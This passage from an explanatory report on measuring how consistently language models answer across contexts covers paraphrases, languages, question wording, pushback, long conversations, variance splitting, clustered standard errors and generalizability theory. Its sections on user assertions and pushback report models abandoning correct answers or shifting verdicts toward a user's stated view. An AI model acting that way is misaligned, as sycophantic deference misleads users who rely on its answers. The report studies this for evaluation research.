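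Newer models seem more consistent, though the evidence is thin. Madur (2026), in *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, tested Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3.5-397B on 100 moral scenarios, with reasoning on and with it off or at its minimum. The scenarios included ten pairs of paraphrases. In both settings, every model gave the same verdict on both versions of nine or all ten pairs.

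Ten pairs are too few to establish much, since the Wilson interval for nine out of ten is about 60% to 98%. Madur also wrote the scenarios, so they may not represent the ways users would reword a dilemma.

Turning on reasoning changes a model's settings, not its context, but it is a useful comparison. It changed the verdict on 1% to 9% of the scenarios, depending on the model. The stated ethical framework, such as utilitarian or deontological (based on duties), changed more often, at rates of 9% to 19%. Reporting only a model's verdict that an act is wrong is therefore safer than also reporting its stated reason.

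Another ten scenarios each came in three versions that differed in a detail about a person, such as their race, age or criminal history. DeepSeek-V3.1 gave conflicting verdicts on three of the ten without reasoning and on one with reasoning. Some of these differences in verdict may be justified, since a criminal record can be relevant to a moral question in a way that race is not.

### Language and the form of the question

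*Same Judgment, Different Yes* (Huang, Lu and Cai, 2026) tested eight models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6.1 sol, on up to 105 short moral stories in English, Chinese, German, Japanese, Korean and French. The researchers collected 1.1 million replies and calculated, for each story, the share of clear replies that took one side, such as calling the act wrong.

Changing the language moved these shares less than changing the model. When a model chose between two lettered statements, its shares in two languages differed by 0.10 on average, while two models answering in the same language differed by 0.15. When models answered in a free-form sentence, the average difference between languages was 0.07. These averages don't rule out large shifts on a few stories, and the study covers moral verdicts, not factual recall.

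Each model also kept its own pattern of differences from the other models across languages. The researchers subtracted what the models had in common in each language, then looked for the closest match to each of the 48 combinations of model and language. With lettered choices, the closest match was the same model in another language for 39 of the 48, compared with about five expected by chance. The number fell to 15 with free sentences, possibly because those verdicts were more often unanimous, which leaves less detail to match.

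The form of the question also affected the answers. When choosing between two lettered statements, models picked the second about 55% of the time. They also tended to answer "no" to yes-or-no questions, so they condemned an act about 22 percentage points less often, on average, when asked whether it was wrong than when asked whether it was right. A tester who used only one of these wordings would get a misleading verdict on many stories, even if the ranking of stories from best to worst hardly changed.

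Negative questions cause a different problem. If someone asks "Do you not agree with what Elsa did?", a model that disagrees with her might reply "Yes, I don't agree" or "No, I don't agree". The preferred reply varies across languages and across constructions within a language. The opening "yes" or "no" conflicted with the rest of the sentence in 3% of replies to plain questions and 31% of replies to negative ones.

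A program that reads only the opening word would record many of these as changed judgments. When the researchers had another model, Claude Sonnet 5, read the whole sentence, the verdicts closely matched those from freely written answers (a correlation of 0.94). Native readers agreed with Claude Sonnet 5 on 95.5% of 400 replies, though nobody checked the Korean and French replies this way. A tester can avoid most of the problem by reading whole sentences, or by asking in both wordings and both orders and averaging the results.

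### Short and long answers

Most questionnaires ask a model for a letter or a word, but users often receive several paragraphs. In *Do Language Models Think Consistently?*, Nair and Wang (2025) compared short and long answers to 1,360 everyday dilemmas, such as whether to confront a friend who keeps taking your food. They tested five families of models with fewer than ten billion parameters.

In the short format, the model chose between two actions that each stood for a set of values, such as honesty and courage for one and privacy for the other. The researchers used TrueSkill, a method for rating players in team games, to estimate how much weight the model gave each of 301 values. They treated each action as a team, its values as the players, and the model's choice as the match result. In the long format, the model wrote 5, 10 or 20 arguments, putting those for its preferred values first.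 GPT-4o then identified the values in each argument.

The two sets of preferences correlated only weakly, and post-training improved the match slightly. Asking for 10 or 20 arguments gave fairly similar preferences, but asking for five gave noticeably different ones. Preferences were also less consistent for broad public issues, such as crime and automation, than for everyday dilemmas.

Nair and Wang compared preferences inferred by two different methods, so these results don't show that a model recommends confronting the friend in a one-word answer and advises against it in a long one. The order of a list of arguments may be a poor guide to a verdict. Some of the mismatch is also sampling noise, since the preferences varied when they sampled the same long answer ten times, especially for the OLMo model. A direct test would extract the recommendation from each long answer and compare it with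 the one-word answer.

### What users say they believe

Lee and Chowdhary (2025), in *AssertBench*, tested seven models from 2024 and 2025 on 2,000 true statements. In one prompt the user wrote "I know that this statement is factually correct", and in another the user claimed to know that it was incorrect. In a third, neutral prompt, the user said they didn't know. Lee and Chowdhary hold that a model should give the same verdict whichever side the user takes.

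Most models' answers moved towards the user's view. OpenAI's o3-mini had the largest swings mentioned. Its accuracy rose by over 35% when the user called the statement correct and fell by nearly 30% when the user called it incorrect. Claude 3.5 Haiku was an exception, because its accuracy rose in both cases.

Most of the models also kept their wrong verdicts from the neutral prompt more often than their correct ones. Lee and Chowdhary compare this to overconfidence in people who know little. A simpler explanation may be that models keep the verdicts they are confident in, right or wrong. For five of the seven, stated confidence was higher for the verdicts they kept than for those they changed, with averages of about 89% and 71% for o3-mini. Giving way mainly when unsure is roughly the right policy under the earlier calculation, but we can't use that calculation to judge whether these models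 gave way too easily.

The wording of a claim in the context also matters. Du, Wastl and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It*, worded false claims about 3,462 facts in 19 ways, such as "The capital of France might be London" and "My brother believes the capital of France is London". For each of 16 open models with 1 to 30 billion parameters, they analysed only the facts that the model got right without the claim. After each claim, they asked the model about both the true answer and the false one, and counted the claim as accepted only if the model rejected the true answer and affirmed the false one.

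Some of the differences make sense. Models accepted claims less often when the user hedged or attributed them to a relative, and more often when the user cited an authority. But they also accepted claims more often than average when the user gave a command ("Remember that London is the capital of France"), appealed to emotion or used a tone suited to a small child, none of which adds any evidence.

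Suppositions also worked well, but "accepted" is the wrong word for them. If a user writes "Suppose London is the capital of France" and then asks whether London is the capital, "yes" is a sensible answer within the supposition and shouldn't count as a change of position.

Larger models in the Llama and Gemma families accepted fewer false claims than smaller ones, and instruction-tuned models usually accepted fewer than their untuned versions. However, tuning raised Qwen3 8B's rate of accepting false claims by 18 percentage points.

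The most persuasive wording can differ between tests. *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026) tested five models that handle images and text. A plain statement by the user changed the answer in 58% of cases on average, compared with 45% for an appeal to authority and 40% for social pressure.

### Pushback after an answer

A model can also change its answer when a user challenges it. *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that asking only "Are you sure?" changed 4% to 11% of answers, depending on the model, while an explicit false claim changed 15% to 34%. The lower figures are hard to interpret because a model can also change its answer when it is simply asked the same question again.

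Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, used a control to measure how much a user's objection changes a model's answers. They replayed a short conversation in which the model answered a question, the user objected, and the model had to answer again. They then replayed it with only the objection deleted. The effect of an objection is the rate of changed answers with it minus the rate without it. They tested eleven recent models on 240 short moral stories and a set of arithmetic problems, for a total of about 760,000 replays.

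On the moral stories, changes in verdict depended heavily on the kind of objection the user made. The table gives the rise in changed verdicts, in percentage points, when the user stated the opposite opinion fairly confidently and when the user mildly disputed the answer without offering another.

| Model | User states the opposite opinion | User only disputes the answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 38.1 | 4.7 |
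| Claude Sonnet 5 | 25.5 | 4.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13.1 | 21.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.9 | 15.2 |

Across ten of the models, the two kinds of objection gave almost unrelated rankings, with an average correlation of −0.01. The claim that a model gives way under pressure is therefore too vague to test unless it specifies the kind of pressure.

The models changed their verdicts most on stories where their answers had varied before the test, when Huang and Zhang sampled each model 21 times per story. On ten stories where Claude Sonnet 5's samples were clearly split, the opposite opinion raised its rate of changed verdicts by 92 percentage points. On stories where all 21 samples agreed, the same opinion still raised the rate by 17.5 points. The opposite opinion had no measurable effect on Claude Opus 5, even on stories where its samples had been split.

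Sometimes a model appears to defer to the user when it is only returning to its usual answer. When the researchers inserted one of a model's own minority answers into the transcript as its earlier reply, most models tended to return to their usual answer, almost regardless of what the user said next. A tester who happens to start from an unusual sample may see the same change and mistakenly attribute it to what the user said.

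Moral stories have no answer key, so the arithmetic problems were needed to show whether changed answers were better. When challenged, one model reworked the problem and corrected itself, while another abandoned correct answers without showing any work. A single rate of changed answers would not distinguish between the two.

The Trojan War table lacks this kind of control. The tester never asked the question a second time without an objection, so we can't tell how much of the fall in "yes" answers was due to the user's insistence.

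### Long conversations

Several studies have looked for drift, a gradual change of position as a conversation goes on. *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (2026) examined 300 five-turn conversations between ten models and simulated users. The model's verdict stayed the same throughout in only 31.5% of them. In 44% of the conversations where the user had taken a side, the model started with a different verdict and ended on the user's side.

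The most common change from one turn to the next was from neutral to agreement, followed by neutral to disagreement. A model that first sets out both sides and later gives an opinion hasn't necessarily contradicted itself. Another language model classified all the verdicts, so any inconsistency in its labels would also look like drift.

In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked a model for its position on a question, had it carry out a long task, and then asked the question again. In one task, two models debated a moral dilemma or a safety question for ten rounds. In another, one model tried to persuade the other. In others, models read political texts of up to 80,000 words or did their own research on the web.

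| Task | Share of stated positions that changed |
|---|---|
| Debate | 24% (GPT-OSS-120B) to 55% (GPT-5) |
| Persuasion | 24% (GPT-OSS-120B) to 73% (GPT-5) |
| Reading | 7% (GPT-OSS-120B) to 27% (Grok 4) |
| Research | 2% (GPT-5) to 11% (Grok 4) |

The debate and persuasion figures probably overstate how often positions change in ordinary use. The researchers chose safety questions on which the paired models initially disagreed, and moral questions on which models often disagree. They also told each debater to take a side, so some later answers may continue the assigned role. The percentages also include any changes that would have come from asking again, because there was no control like Huang and Zhang's.

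A change can be reasonable, since ten rounds of good arguments or a long book on gun control may contain reasons to reconsider. To judge whether a model overreacted, a tester would need to assess the arguments or compare how much its answers change after strong arguments and after weak ones of the same length.

In the persuasion task, the models' stated positions changed early, while their choices of action kept changing as the conversation grew longer. The two didn't always change together. After debates, Claude Sonnet 4 changed 25% of its stated positions and 40% of its actions, while GPT-5 changed 55% of its positions and 41% of its actions. What a model says late in a conversation may therefore be a poor predictor of what it will do.

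A model can also drift from the role its developer assigned over a long conversation. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) cites an experiment in which an older model, LLaMA-2-70B, drifted significantly from its assigned personality within eight rounds of talking to itself. In the experiments of *Drift No More?* (2025), however, models' departures from a user's instructions levelled off, and reminders reduced them. Those experiments tracked only instructions, so the results may not apply to models' claims about the world.

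A user's views may change over many separate conversations, and a model with a memory should take account of the changes. *BeliefShift* (Myakala, Agrawal and Manche, 2026) tests models on 2,400 sequences of conversations about health, politics, personal values and products. Models that adapted strongly to the user were more prone to drift, while those that kept closer to the facts missed legitimate updates. A test that rewarded only unchanged answers would favour the models that missed these updates.

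## How can sampling noise be separated from differences between contexts?

Suppose a model answers "yes" in 20 of 20 samples for one wording of a question and in 18 of 20 for a paraphrase. The difference may come from the wording or from chance. If the model's true rate were 95% for both wordings, the two counts would still differ by at least two about a quarter of the time. To find out how much context matters, a tester has to estimate how much the answers would vary by chance alone.

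### Splitting the variance

Score each answer to the Trojan War question as Y = 1 if it is "yes, in some form" and Y = 0 otherwise. Let p_c be the probability of a 1 in context c, and let μ be the average of p_c across contexts. Then

$$Y-\mu = (Y-p_c) + (p_c-\mu)$$

Here Y − p_c is the distance between one sample and the rate in its own context, and p_c − μ is the distance between that context's rate and the overall average. Now square both sides and average over all samples and contexts. The product of the two distances drops out, because Y − p_c averages zero within every context. This leaves the law of total variance:

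$$\mathrm{Var}(Y) = \underbrace{E[\,p_c(1-p_c)\,]}_{\text{within contexts}} + \underbrace{\mathrm{Var}(p_c)}_{\text{between contexts}}$$

The within-context part uses the fact that a yes-or-no outcome with probability p has variance p(1 − p). This is 0 if the model always gives the same answer and reaches its maximum of 0.25 when the answers split evenly.

The five invented contexts from the Trojan War table give these figures:

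| Context | Share of "yes" (p) | Within: p(1 − p) | Between: (p − 0.78)² |
|---|---|---|---|
| The plain question | 1.00 | 0 | 0.048 |
| A paraphrase | 0.95 | 0.048 | 0.029 |
| The question in Greek | 0.90 | 0.090 | 0.014 |
| After the user insists | 0.20 | 0.160 | 0.336 |
| After a long conversation | 0.85 | 0.128 | 0.005 |
| Average | 0.78 | 0.085 | 0.087 |

The two parts add up to 0.172, the variance of the 100 pooled answers (0.78 × 0.22). About half of this variance is between contexts, and the insistent user accounts for nearly four-fifths of that half.

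These figures describe the 100 answers. To estimate the same quantities for the model, we must correct for the small numbers of samples and contexts. Observed rates differ by chance even between contexts where the model behaves identically. With m samples per context, this adds the within-context variance divided by m to the variance between observed rates. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) applies the same split to test questions instead of contexts and subtracts this excess. In a test with five samples per question, leaving out the correction produced errors of about 70% in one estimate of the between-question variance, even with 2,000 questions. More questions didn't help because the estimate for every question had the same bias.

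Wang doesn't correct for the number of questions, which makes little difference when there are hundreds. With only five contexts, we should divide the sum of squared differences by four instead of five, which gives 0.108. Subtracting the chance variation gives a between-context variance of about 0.104. The corrected within-context variance is about 0.090.

### How precise is the 78%?

If we treat the 100 answers as independent, the standard error of the average is √(0.172/100), or about 0.04, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 70% to 86%. But 20 answers from one context are not 20 independent pieces of evidence about contexts in general, because sampling the insistent user's conversation another 20 times would only tell us more about that conversation.

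For a claim about contexts in general, the sample size is the number of contexts, which is five. The standard error is then √(0.108/5), or about 0.15. With so few contexts, the 95% interval needs a larger multiplier than usual (2.78 instead of 1.96), and it runs from 37% to 119%. A share can't exceed 100%, so the interval mainly shows that five contexts are too few for a precise estimate.

Statisticians get the same result from a *clustered standard error*. If y_ci is answer i in context c, ȳ is the overall average, n is the number of answers and k the number of contexts, then

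$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{k}{k-1}\cdot\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{c}\Big(\sum_{i}(y_{ci}-\bar y)\Big)^2}$$

The formula adds up the deviations in each context before squaring them, so 20 answers that all miss the average in the same direction count as one large deviation instead of 20 small ones. When every context has the same number of samples, as here, the result is exactly the 0.15 above. The formula also works when the numbers differ, though it is unreliable with only a few contexts. The same correction is useful whenever test questions come in groups, such as several questions about one passage. Wang credits Miller (2024) with proposing it for tests of language models and lists not using it as a limitation of his own analysis.

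A tester might instead claim only that the average over these five contexts is 78%. Because this claim doesn't extend to other contexts, the only error comes from sampling within each of the five, and the standard error falls to √(0.090/100), or 0.03.

Each of these standard errors measures variation from different sources, and published results often give the narrowest one without saying so. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, reanalysed the leaderboard for Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 computer tasks. The leaderboard's published intervals include only variation between reruns of the same tasks, and they don't overlap for four of the 16 pairs of neighbouring models. When Messing also included variation between tasks and between the software setups that run the models, the intervals overlapped for all 16 pairs.

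### The intraclass correlation

The *intraclass correlation* is the between-context share of the total variance:

$$\rho = \frac{\sigma^2_{b}}{\sigma^2_{b}+\sigma^2_{w}} = \frac{0.104}{0.104+0.090} \approx 0.54$$

where σ²_b is the between-context variance and σ²_w the within-context variance. It is also the correlation between two answers from the same context. If ρ is 0, the context makes no difference and a second answer from the same context is as informative as one from a new context. If ρ is 1, every context always gives its own fixed answer, and a second sample from it is worthless.

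With m samples per context, the variance of the average is 1 + (m − 1)ρ times what it would be if each sample came from its own context. Here that factor is about 11, so the average of the 100 answers is about as precise as an average of nine answers from separate contexts.

An intraclass correlation depends on both the model and the set of contexts. If we drop the insistent user and repeat the calculation, the between-context variance falls below 0.001 and ρ falls from 0.54 to about 0.01, because the other four rates differ by hardly more than chance would produce. Reporting that "context explains half the variation in this model's answers" would be badly misleading, since the answers changed in only one of the five contexts.

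### How to spend 100 samples

For k contexts with m samples in each, the standard error of the average is

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2_{b}}{k}+\frac{\sigma^2_{w}}{km}}$$

Adding contexts reduces both terms, while adding samples to the same contexts reduces only the second. The table uses the two components estimated from the Trojan War example.

| Contexts | Samples in each | Total samples | Standard error |
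|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20 | 100 | 0.147 |
| 10 | 10 | 100 | 0.106 |
| 20 | 5 | 100 | 0.078 |
| 50 | 2 | 100 | 0.055 |
| 100 | 1 | 100 | 0.044 |
| 5 | 200 | 1,000 | 0.144 |

Increasing the number of samples from 100 to 1,000 in the same five contexts reduces the standard error by only 0.003. Spreading the original 100 samples over 20 contexts nearly halves the standard error.

With a total of 100 samples, taking one in each of 100 contexts gives the most precise average. But each context's observed rate would then be either 0 or 1, so the tester couldn't separate sampling noise from differences between contexts. Taking two samples in each of 50 contexts lets the tester separate them, though the average is slightly less precise.

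Contexts can also be expensive, since someone has to write them and check that they ask the same thing. If preparing one context costs as much as a samples, the best number of samples per context is

$$m = \sqrt{a\cdot\frac{\sigma^2_{w}}{\sigma^2_{b}}}$$

At a cost of 25 samples per context, this gives between four and five samples in each.

Messing tested the same principle on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions with known answers, by comparing two plans. The first was to ask each question three times with the same prompt. The second was to use estimates from a pilot study to decide whether the next call should go to a new question, a new prompt or a repeat. In practice, this meant adding questions until they ran out and then adding prompts. At the same cost, the first plan's error was 1.6 to 2.4 times the second's.

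A tester comparing two models, or one model before and after an update, should test both on the same contexts. A context that is hard for one is often hard for the other, and subtracting one result from the other cancels this shared difficulty. Wang gives the example of HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. For models that solve about half of them, a difference has to reach about 11 percentage points to be statistically significant if the tester ignores the pairing, about 8 if the tester compares the models problem by problem, and 2 to 4 if the tester also averages many samples per problem.

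All this concerns averages over contexts. For a frequency report about one context, more samples from that context are exactly what the tester needs.

### Where the contexts come from

The formulas assume that the tester drew the contexts at random from a defined population, such as every conversation last month in which a user of some product asked whether the Trojan War happened. For a cross-context report about answer-preserving changes, the population would leave out conversations that gave the model new evidence.

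The five contexts in the example are hand-picked. The tester presumably included an insistent user because insistence seemed likely to change the answer, and the 78% average is weighted as if such users made up a fifth of all conversations. If they were really 2%, and the other four contexts represented the rest, the average would be about 91%. The standard error doesn't reflect this mismatch, because it depends only on how much the chosen contexts differ.

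A tester with no logs to sample from can define a population by, for example, listing paraphrases, languages and conversation histories and drawing combinations at random. Another option is to sample each kind of context separately and weight the results by how common that kind is. With either method, similar contexts provide less information than the same number of independent ones. For example, twenty paraphrases written by one language model may all be phrased in similar ways.

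Psychologists had the same problem with their stimuli. An experimenter who shows people a dozen words usually wants to draw conclusions about words in general, but the standard analysis treated those dozen as the only ones of interest. Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026), in *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, compare this "fixed-effect fallacy" to judging a prompt by a single output. Judging a model by a single prompt is a similar mistake.

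The mistake gets worse with more data. Messing used votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people choose between two models' replies, and had language models judge the same replies. With 100 matches, the 95% intervals from an analysis using one judge and one prompt contained the average over all the judges and prompts about as often as they should. With 2,000 matches, they contained it only 78% of the time, because the extra data had narrowed the interval around the result for that particular judge and prompt.

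### An average, a worst case or a list

Even a precise average over well-chosen contexts may be the wrong thing to report. An average of 78% could come from a model that outputs "yes" 78% of the time in every context, or from one that always outputs "yes" in 78% of contexts and never in the rest. The variance is all within contexts in the first case and all between contexts in the second. Someone deciding whether to rely on the model would want to know which case applies.

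In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) tested eight models on six sets of multiple-choice questions, adding typos, stray spaces, quotation marks or personas to the prompts, or paraphrasing them. Claude Opus 4.5 answered 78.6% correctly with the original prompts and almost exactly the same percentage with each kind of paraphrase, but only 72.2% when runs of extra spaces separated some of the words. Llama 3.1 8B fell from 43.5% to 21.9% with five quotation marks before and after the prompt. An average over all the changes would not have shown how much one of them mattered.

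A worst-case result suits claims such as "the model never denies that there was a war", which a single context can refute. But the lowest measured rate in a set of contexts is partly due to chance. Suppose a model says "yes" 90% of the time in each of 20 contexts, and a tester draws 20 samples from each. The chance that at least one context will show 15 or fewer "yes" answers is 59%, and reporting 75% as the worst case would be wrong. The tester should draw fresh samples from the worst context and report those. The number of contexts tested also matters, since adding more can only lower the minimum.

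When there are only a few contexts and they differ in ways we can name, listing the results for each is best. For example, "Yes in 74 of 80 samples, but in 4 of 20 after the user insisted that the war was legend" is about as short as an average with a standard error and much more informative. An average is more useful when there are too many contexts to list and their results show no simple pattern.

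### Generalizability theory

Real tests vary several things at once, such as the questions, the prompts and the programs that classify the answers. *Generalizability theory*, which Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out in a 1972 book on educational and psychological measurement, extends the variance split to any number of such factors. A "G-study" estimates how much each factor adds to the variance, and a "D-study" uses those estimates to predict the error of other designs, as in the table of ways to allocate 100 samples.

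The theory also provides a measure of how reliably a test tells things apart. Suppose a tester asks a model many historical questions, each in the same k contexts with m samples per context, and wants to know which claims the model affirms more often than others. The *generalizability coefficient* is

$$G = \frac{\sigma^2_{q}}{\sigma^2_{q}+\dfrac{\sigma^2_{qc}}{k}+\dfrac{\sigma^2_{w}}{km}}$$

where σ²_q is the variance between questions, and σ²_qc is the variance from contexts that affect some questions differently from others. A value near 1 means that another random set of contexts would give nearly the same comparison. If the components are 0.06, 0.02 and 0.09 (again invented), 100 samples in one context give a coefficient of 0.74, while five contexts with 20 samples each give 0.92.

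The coefficient excludes any shift that affects all the questions equally, such as when a system prompt makes the model agree with everything a little more often. Such a shift changes the rates but not the comparison, so a tester making a claim about the rates themselves should add the variance of these shifts, divided by k, to the denominator.

Some answers can be unreliable even when the comparison as a whole is reliable. Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, gave 12 models ten questions from international surveys of values. For each model and question, they added the standard deviation across random seeds to the standard deviation across 30 prompts, then divided the sum by the spread between models. The ratio exceeded 1 in 49 of 117 cases, so in those cases the noise from seeds and prompts was larger than the differences between models that the survey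 was supposed to detect.

The median ratio for the question of whether homosexuality is justifiable was fairly good, at 0.57, mainly because several models always gave the highest score. But Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered differently from how it answered the standard prompt on 25 of the 29 other prompts. Someone reporting that model's view would have been wrong to rely on the result for the whole panel.

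The count of 49 depends on how Nguyen and Ahmad combined the two kinds of noise. When sources of noise are independent, their combined variance is the sum of their variances. If seeds and prompts each contribute a standard deviation of 0.6 and the spread between models is 1, this method gives a ratio of noise to spread of 0.85, while adding the standard deviations gives 1.2. Nguyen and Ahmad deliberately added the standard deviations to get an upper bound. However, their ratios for Claude Sonnet 4.6 are probably too low, because its interface doesn't let users set a seed and they recorded no seed noise for it.

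### Why published shares differ

Recent estimates of the share of variation due to prompts range from under 3% to more than half. Haase and colleagues asked 12 models for creative uses of a plastic bottle, using ten prompts and 100 samples for each combination of model and prompt, and scored both the originality and the number of ideas. In his MMLU study, Messing tested three models on 200 questions with four prompts and eight repeats. Romanou and colleagues ran each changed prompt once and recorded whether each answer was right.

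| Study and measure | Share due to prompts | Share due to repeated sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Haase and colleagues, originality | 36% | 11% |
| Haase and colleagues, number of ideas | 4% | 34% |
| Messing, average MMLU accuracy | 2.7% | under 1% |
| Romanou and colleagues, most open models | about half | included in the prompt share |
| Romanou and colleagues, commercial models | over a quarter | included in the prompt share |

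The choice of prompts explains much of the difference. Originality rose with some of Haase and colleagues' prompts, which told the model to be bold and weird or said it was the most creative person on the planet. The four prompts with only minor changes, such as synonyms or typing errors, scored about the same as the original. The 36% therefore mostly reflects instructions that encouraged different answers. None of the prompts was meant to change the number of ideas, which probably explains why they had so little effect on it.

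One faulty prompt can dominate the result. Messing excluded a fifth MMLU prompt that did not ask for a letter. As a result of that omission, many replies ran on until the software cut them off. Counting those replies as wrong would have raised the share due to prompts from 2.7% to 70%, even though the models might well have been able to answer correctly.

The studies also measure the variance of different things. Romanou and colleagues included MMLU as well, and found that changes to the prompt accounted for over half of the variance there. Their figure concerns single answers, while Messing's concerns the average over all the questions. Leaving out the terms for models and temperatures, the variance of that average with N questions, V prompts and R repeats is

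$$\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{question}}}{N}+\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{prompt}}}{V}+\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{question}\times\text{prompt}}}{NV}+\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{repeat}}}{NVR}$$

When a new prompt causes gains and losses that cancel out, the change falls under the question-by-prompt term. Messing's design divides this term by 800, so it hardly affects the average, but every flipped answer adds to Romanou and colleagues' share of flipped answers. Their changes were also harsher than Messing's rewordings, since their typo setting gave each word a 50% chance of being altered.

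Romanou and colleagues ran each change only once, so they couldn't tell whether an answer changed because of a typo or would have changed anyway. For this reason, they describe their prompt share as an upper bound. They ran Claude Opus 4.5 at a temperature of 0, which reduces the problem but may not remove it.

Even when a study separates sampling noise from differences between contexts, the share of variance due to each depends on temperature. For a yes-or-no outcome, the total variance depends only on the overall rate, so if a lower temperature leaves that rate unchanged, the variance between contexts must rise by as much as the variance within them falls. In the Trojan War example, a temperature near 0 might turn the five rates into 100%, 100%, 100%, 0% and 100%. The total variance would be 0.16, close to the original 0.172, but all of it would be between contexts. Wang found this pattern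 when comparing pairs of models on CRUXEval, a set of programming questions. Most of the variance came from differences between questions at a temperature of 0.2 and from repeated sampling at 0.8, while the total stayed about the same.

One source's share of the variance can also rise because another source's variance fell. If prompts contribute a variance of 0.03 and questions contribute 0.15, the prompt share is 17%. If the questions were all about equally easy, they might contribute only 0.03, and the prompt share would be 50% even though the model was no more sensitive to prompts. Studies should therefore report the variances as well as the percentages.

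The program that classifies the answers can add more variance than the prompts or the sampling. Messing used three language models as judges to test whether models' replies were safe. Differences between the judges, including those that depended on the particular reply or prompt, accounted for 73% of the variance of the average, while the overall effect of prompt wording accounted for less than 0.5%. Using three judges and three prompts instead of one of each cut the standard error by 49% at nine times the cost. Running every combination of the three judges, five prompts and eight repeats cut it by only another 5%, at 120 times the original cost. A tester who uses a model to classify outputs by content should try more than one model.

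Averaging over contexts, prompts or models removes only the errors that differ between them. Hardy and Kim (2026), in *Knowledge without Wisdom*, had 16 models rate transcripts of primary-school maths lessons, and compared the ratings with how much the teachers' students learned. The choice of model and prompt reliably accounted for only 15% of the error. All the models shared much of the remaining error, and combining their ratings by vote made them match student learning less closely.

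## When does one belief explain a model's answers to different questions?

A model that answers "Canberra" every time someone asks for the capital of Australia may have learned only that one reply. Suppose it also answers that Australia's parliament meets in Canberra, and that a new ambassador to Australia would be posted there rather than to Sydney. A belief that Canberra is the capital can explain these answers too, but a memorised reply can't, because neither question asked for the capital.

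*Illusions of Confidence?* (2026) puts this comparison in terms of probability. It asks whether a model's knowledge of a fact is "structured", meaning connected to neighbouring facts, or isolated. By Bayes' theorem,

$$\frac{P(\text{structured}\mid\text{answers})}{P(\text{isolated}\mid\text{answers})}=\frac{P(\text{structured})}{P(\text{isolated})}\times\frac{P(\text{answers}\mid\text{structured})}{P(\text{answers}\mid\text{isolated})}$$

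Suppose a model with structured knowledge answers each neighbouring question correctly 90% of the time, and a model that memorised only the capital does so 50% of the time. Both always answer "Canberra" to the original question, so asking it another hundred times doesn't change the odds that a model has structured knowledge. Four correct answers to neighbouring questions multiply those odds by (0.9/0.5)⁴, or about 10, if the answers are independent. Nobody can observe the real probabilities, as the paper concedes, so researchers have to approximate them. The method also counts only correct answers, so it would miss an equally coherent false belief.

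### What a belief has to do

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose four standards for a representation inside the network, which is a pattern in the numbers it computes that marks a sentence as true or false. A representation can meet each standard to a greater or lesser degree.

| Standard | What it requires | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
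| Accuracy | The representation is mostly right about settled facts that the model should know. | It marks "Penguins can fly" as true. |
| Coherence | It roughly obeys logic and probability, survives rewording and extends to combined sentences. | It marks "the cup is to the right of the dog" as true and "the dog is to the left of the cup" as false. |
| Uniformity | The same way of reading it works across subjects. | It works for the sizes of numbers but not for the locations of cities. |
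| Use | It helps determine what the model outputs. | The model's answers would be the same without it. |

No single standard is enough to show that one belief explains a model's answers to different questions. Earlier researchers had trained a *probe*, a small program that reads a network's internal numbers, to tell true sentences from false ones. It was right over 80% of the time on common facts, but its accuracy fell to between 40% and 60% when Herrmann and Levinstein added negated sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France". Coherence alone is too easy to satisfy, because a representation of what most Westerners believe could also be coherent.

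Herrmann and Levinstein look inside the network because they doubt that behaviour alone can reveal stable beliefs in a language model. Economists can find out what people believe by offering them bets, but a model can't collect winnings and may not care about money. But they accept that many theories of belief don't require an internal representation of truth.

One such theory is *interpretationism*. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, quote Goldstein and Lederman's version. In this version, a system has certain beliefs and desires if and only if we can predict its actions well enough by supposing that it is rational and has those beliefs and desires. The definition doesn't specify how good the predictions must be, but it lets a tester investigate a system's beliefs from its outputs.

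Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, also argue for studying behaviour, because probes may not distinguish belief from *acceptance*. To accept a claim is to treat it as a good enough basis for action, whether or not one believes it. During a trial, a lawyer may accept that her client is innocent. Beliefs respond to evidence and stay the same across contexts, while acceptance can change with what is at stake. To tell them apart, a tester must vary the stakes while keeping the evidence the same. Some philosophers think beliefs also vary with context, because a person's beliefs come in fragments that different situations bring out. Finding such fragments would also take tests in many contexts.

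### Sixteen questions about one unknown

Smolin and Wilder test whether a single number can explain a model's answers to many questions about the same unknown. They gave nine models 500 cases in each of three domains:

- **Kidney disease.** Each case is a health profile from a US national survey, and the unknown is whether the person has chronic kidney disease.
- **Werewolf.** In this game, players try to identify the hidden werewolves among them. Each case is the transcript of a game so far, and the unknown is whether a particular player is a werewolf.
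- **Forecasting.** Each case describes a social-science experiment, and the unknown is whether the average result was higher in condition A than in condition B.

For each case, Smolin and Wilder collected 16 outputs at a temperature of 1. Three prompts asked how likely the unknown was to be true. The model had to give a number, choose one of five ranges of probability, or choose a phrase between "very unlikely" and "very likely". The other 13 prompts asked for a decision, such as whether to screen the patient. One left the standard for deciding up to the model, and the other 12 specified it in one of three framings, shown here for kidney disease.

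| Framing | Instruction | Probability needed to act |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | Screen if the probability of disease is at least 20%. | 20% |
| Bet | Gain 4 points if the patient has the disease, lose 1 if not. | 20% |
| Costs | Missing a patient with the disease costs 4 times as much as screening one without it. | 20% |

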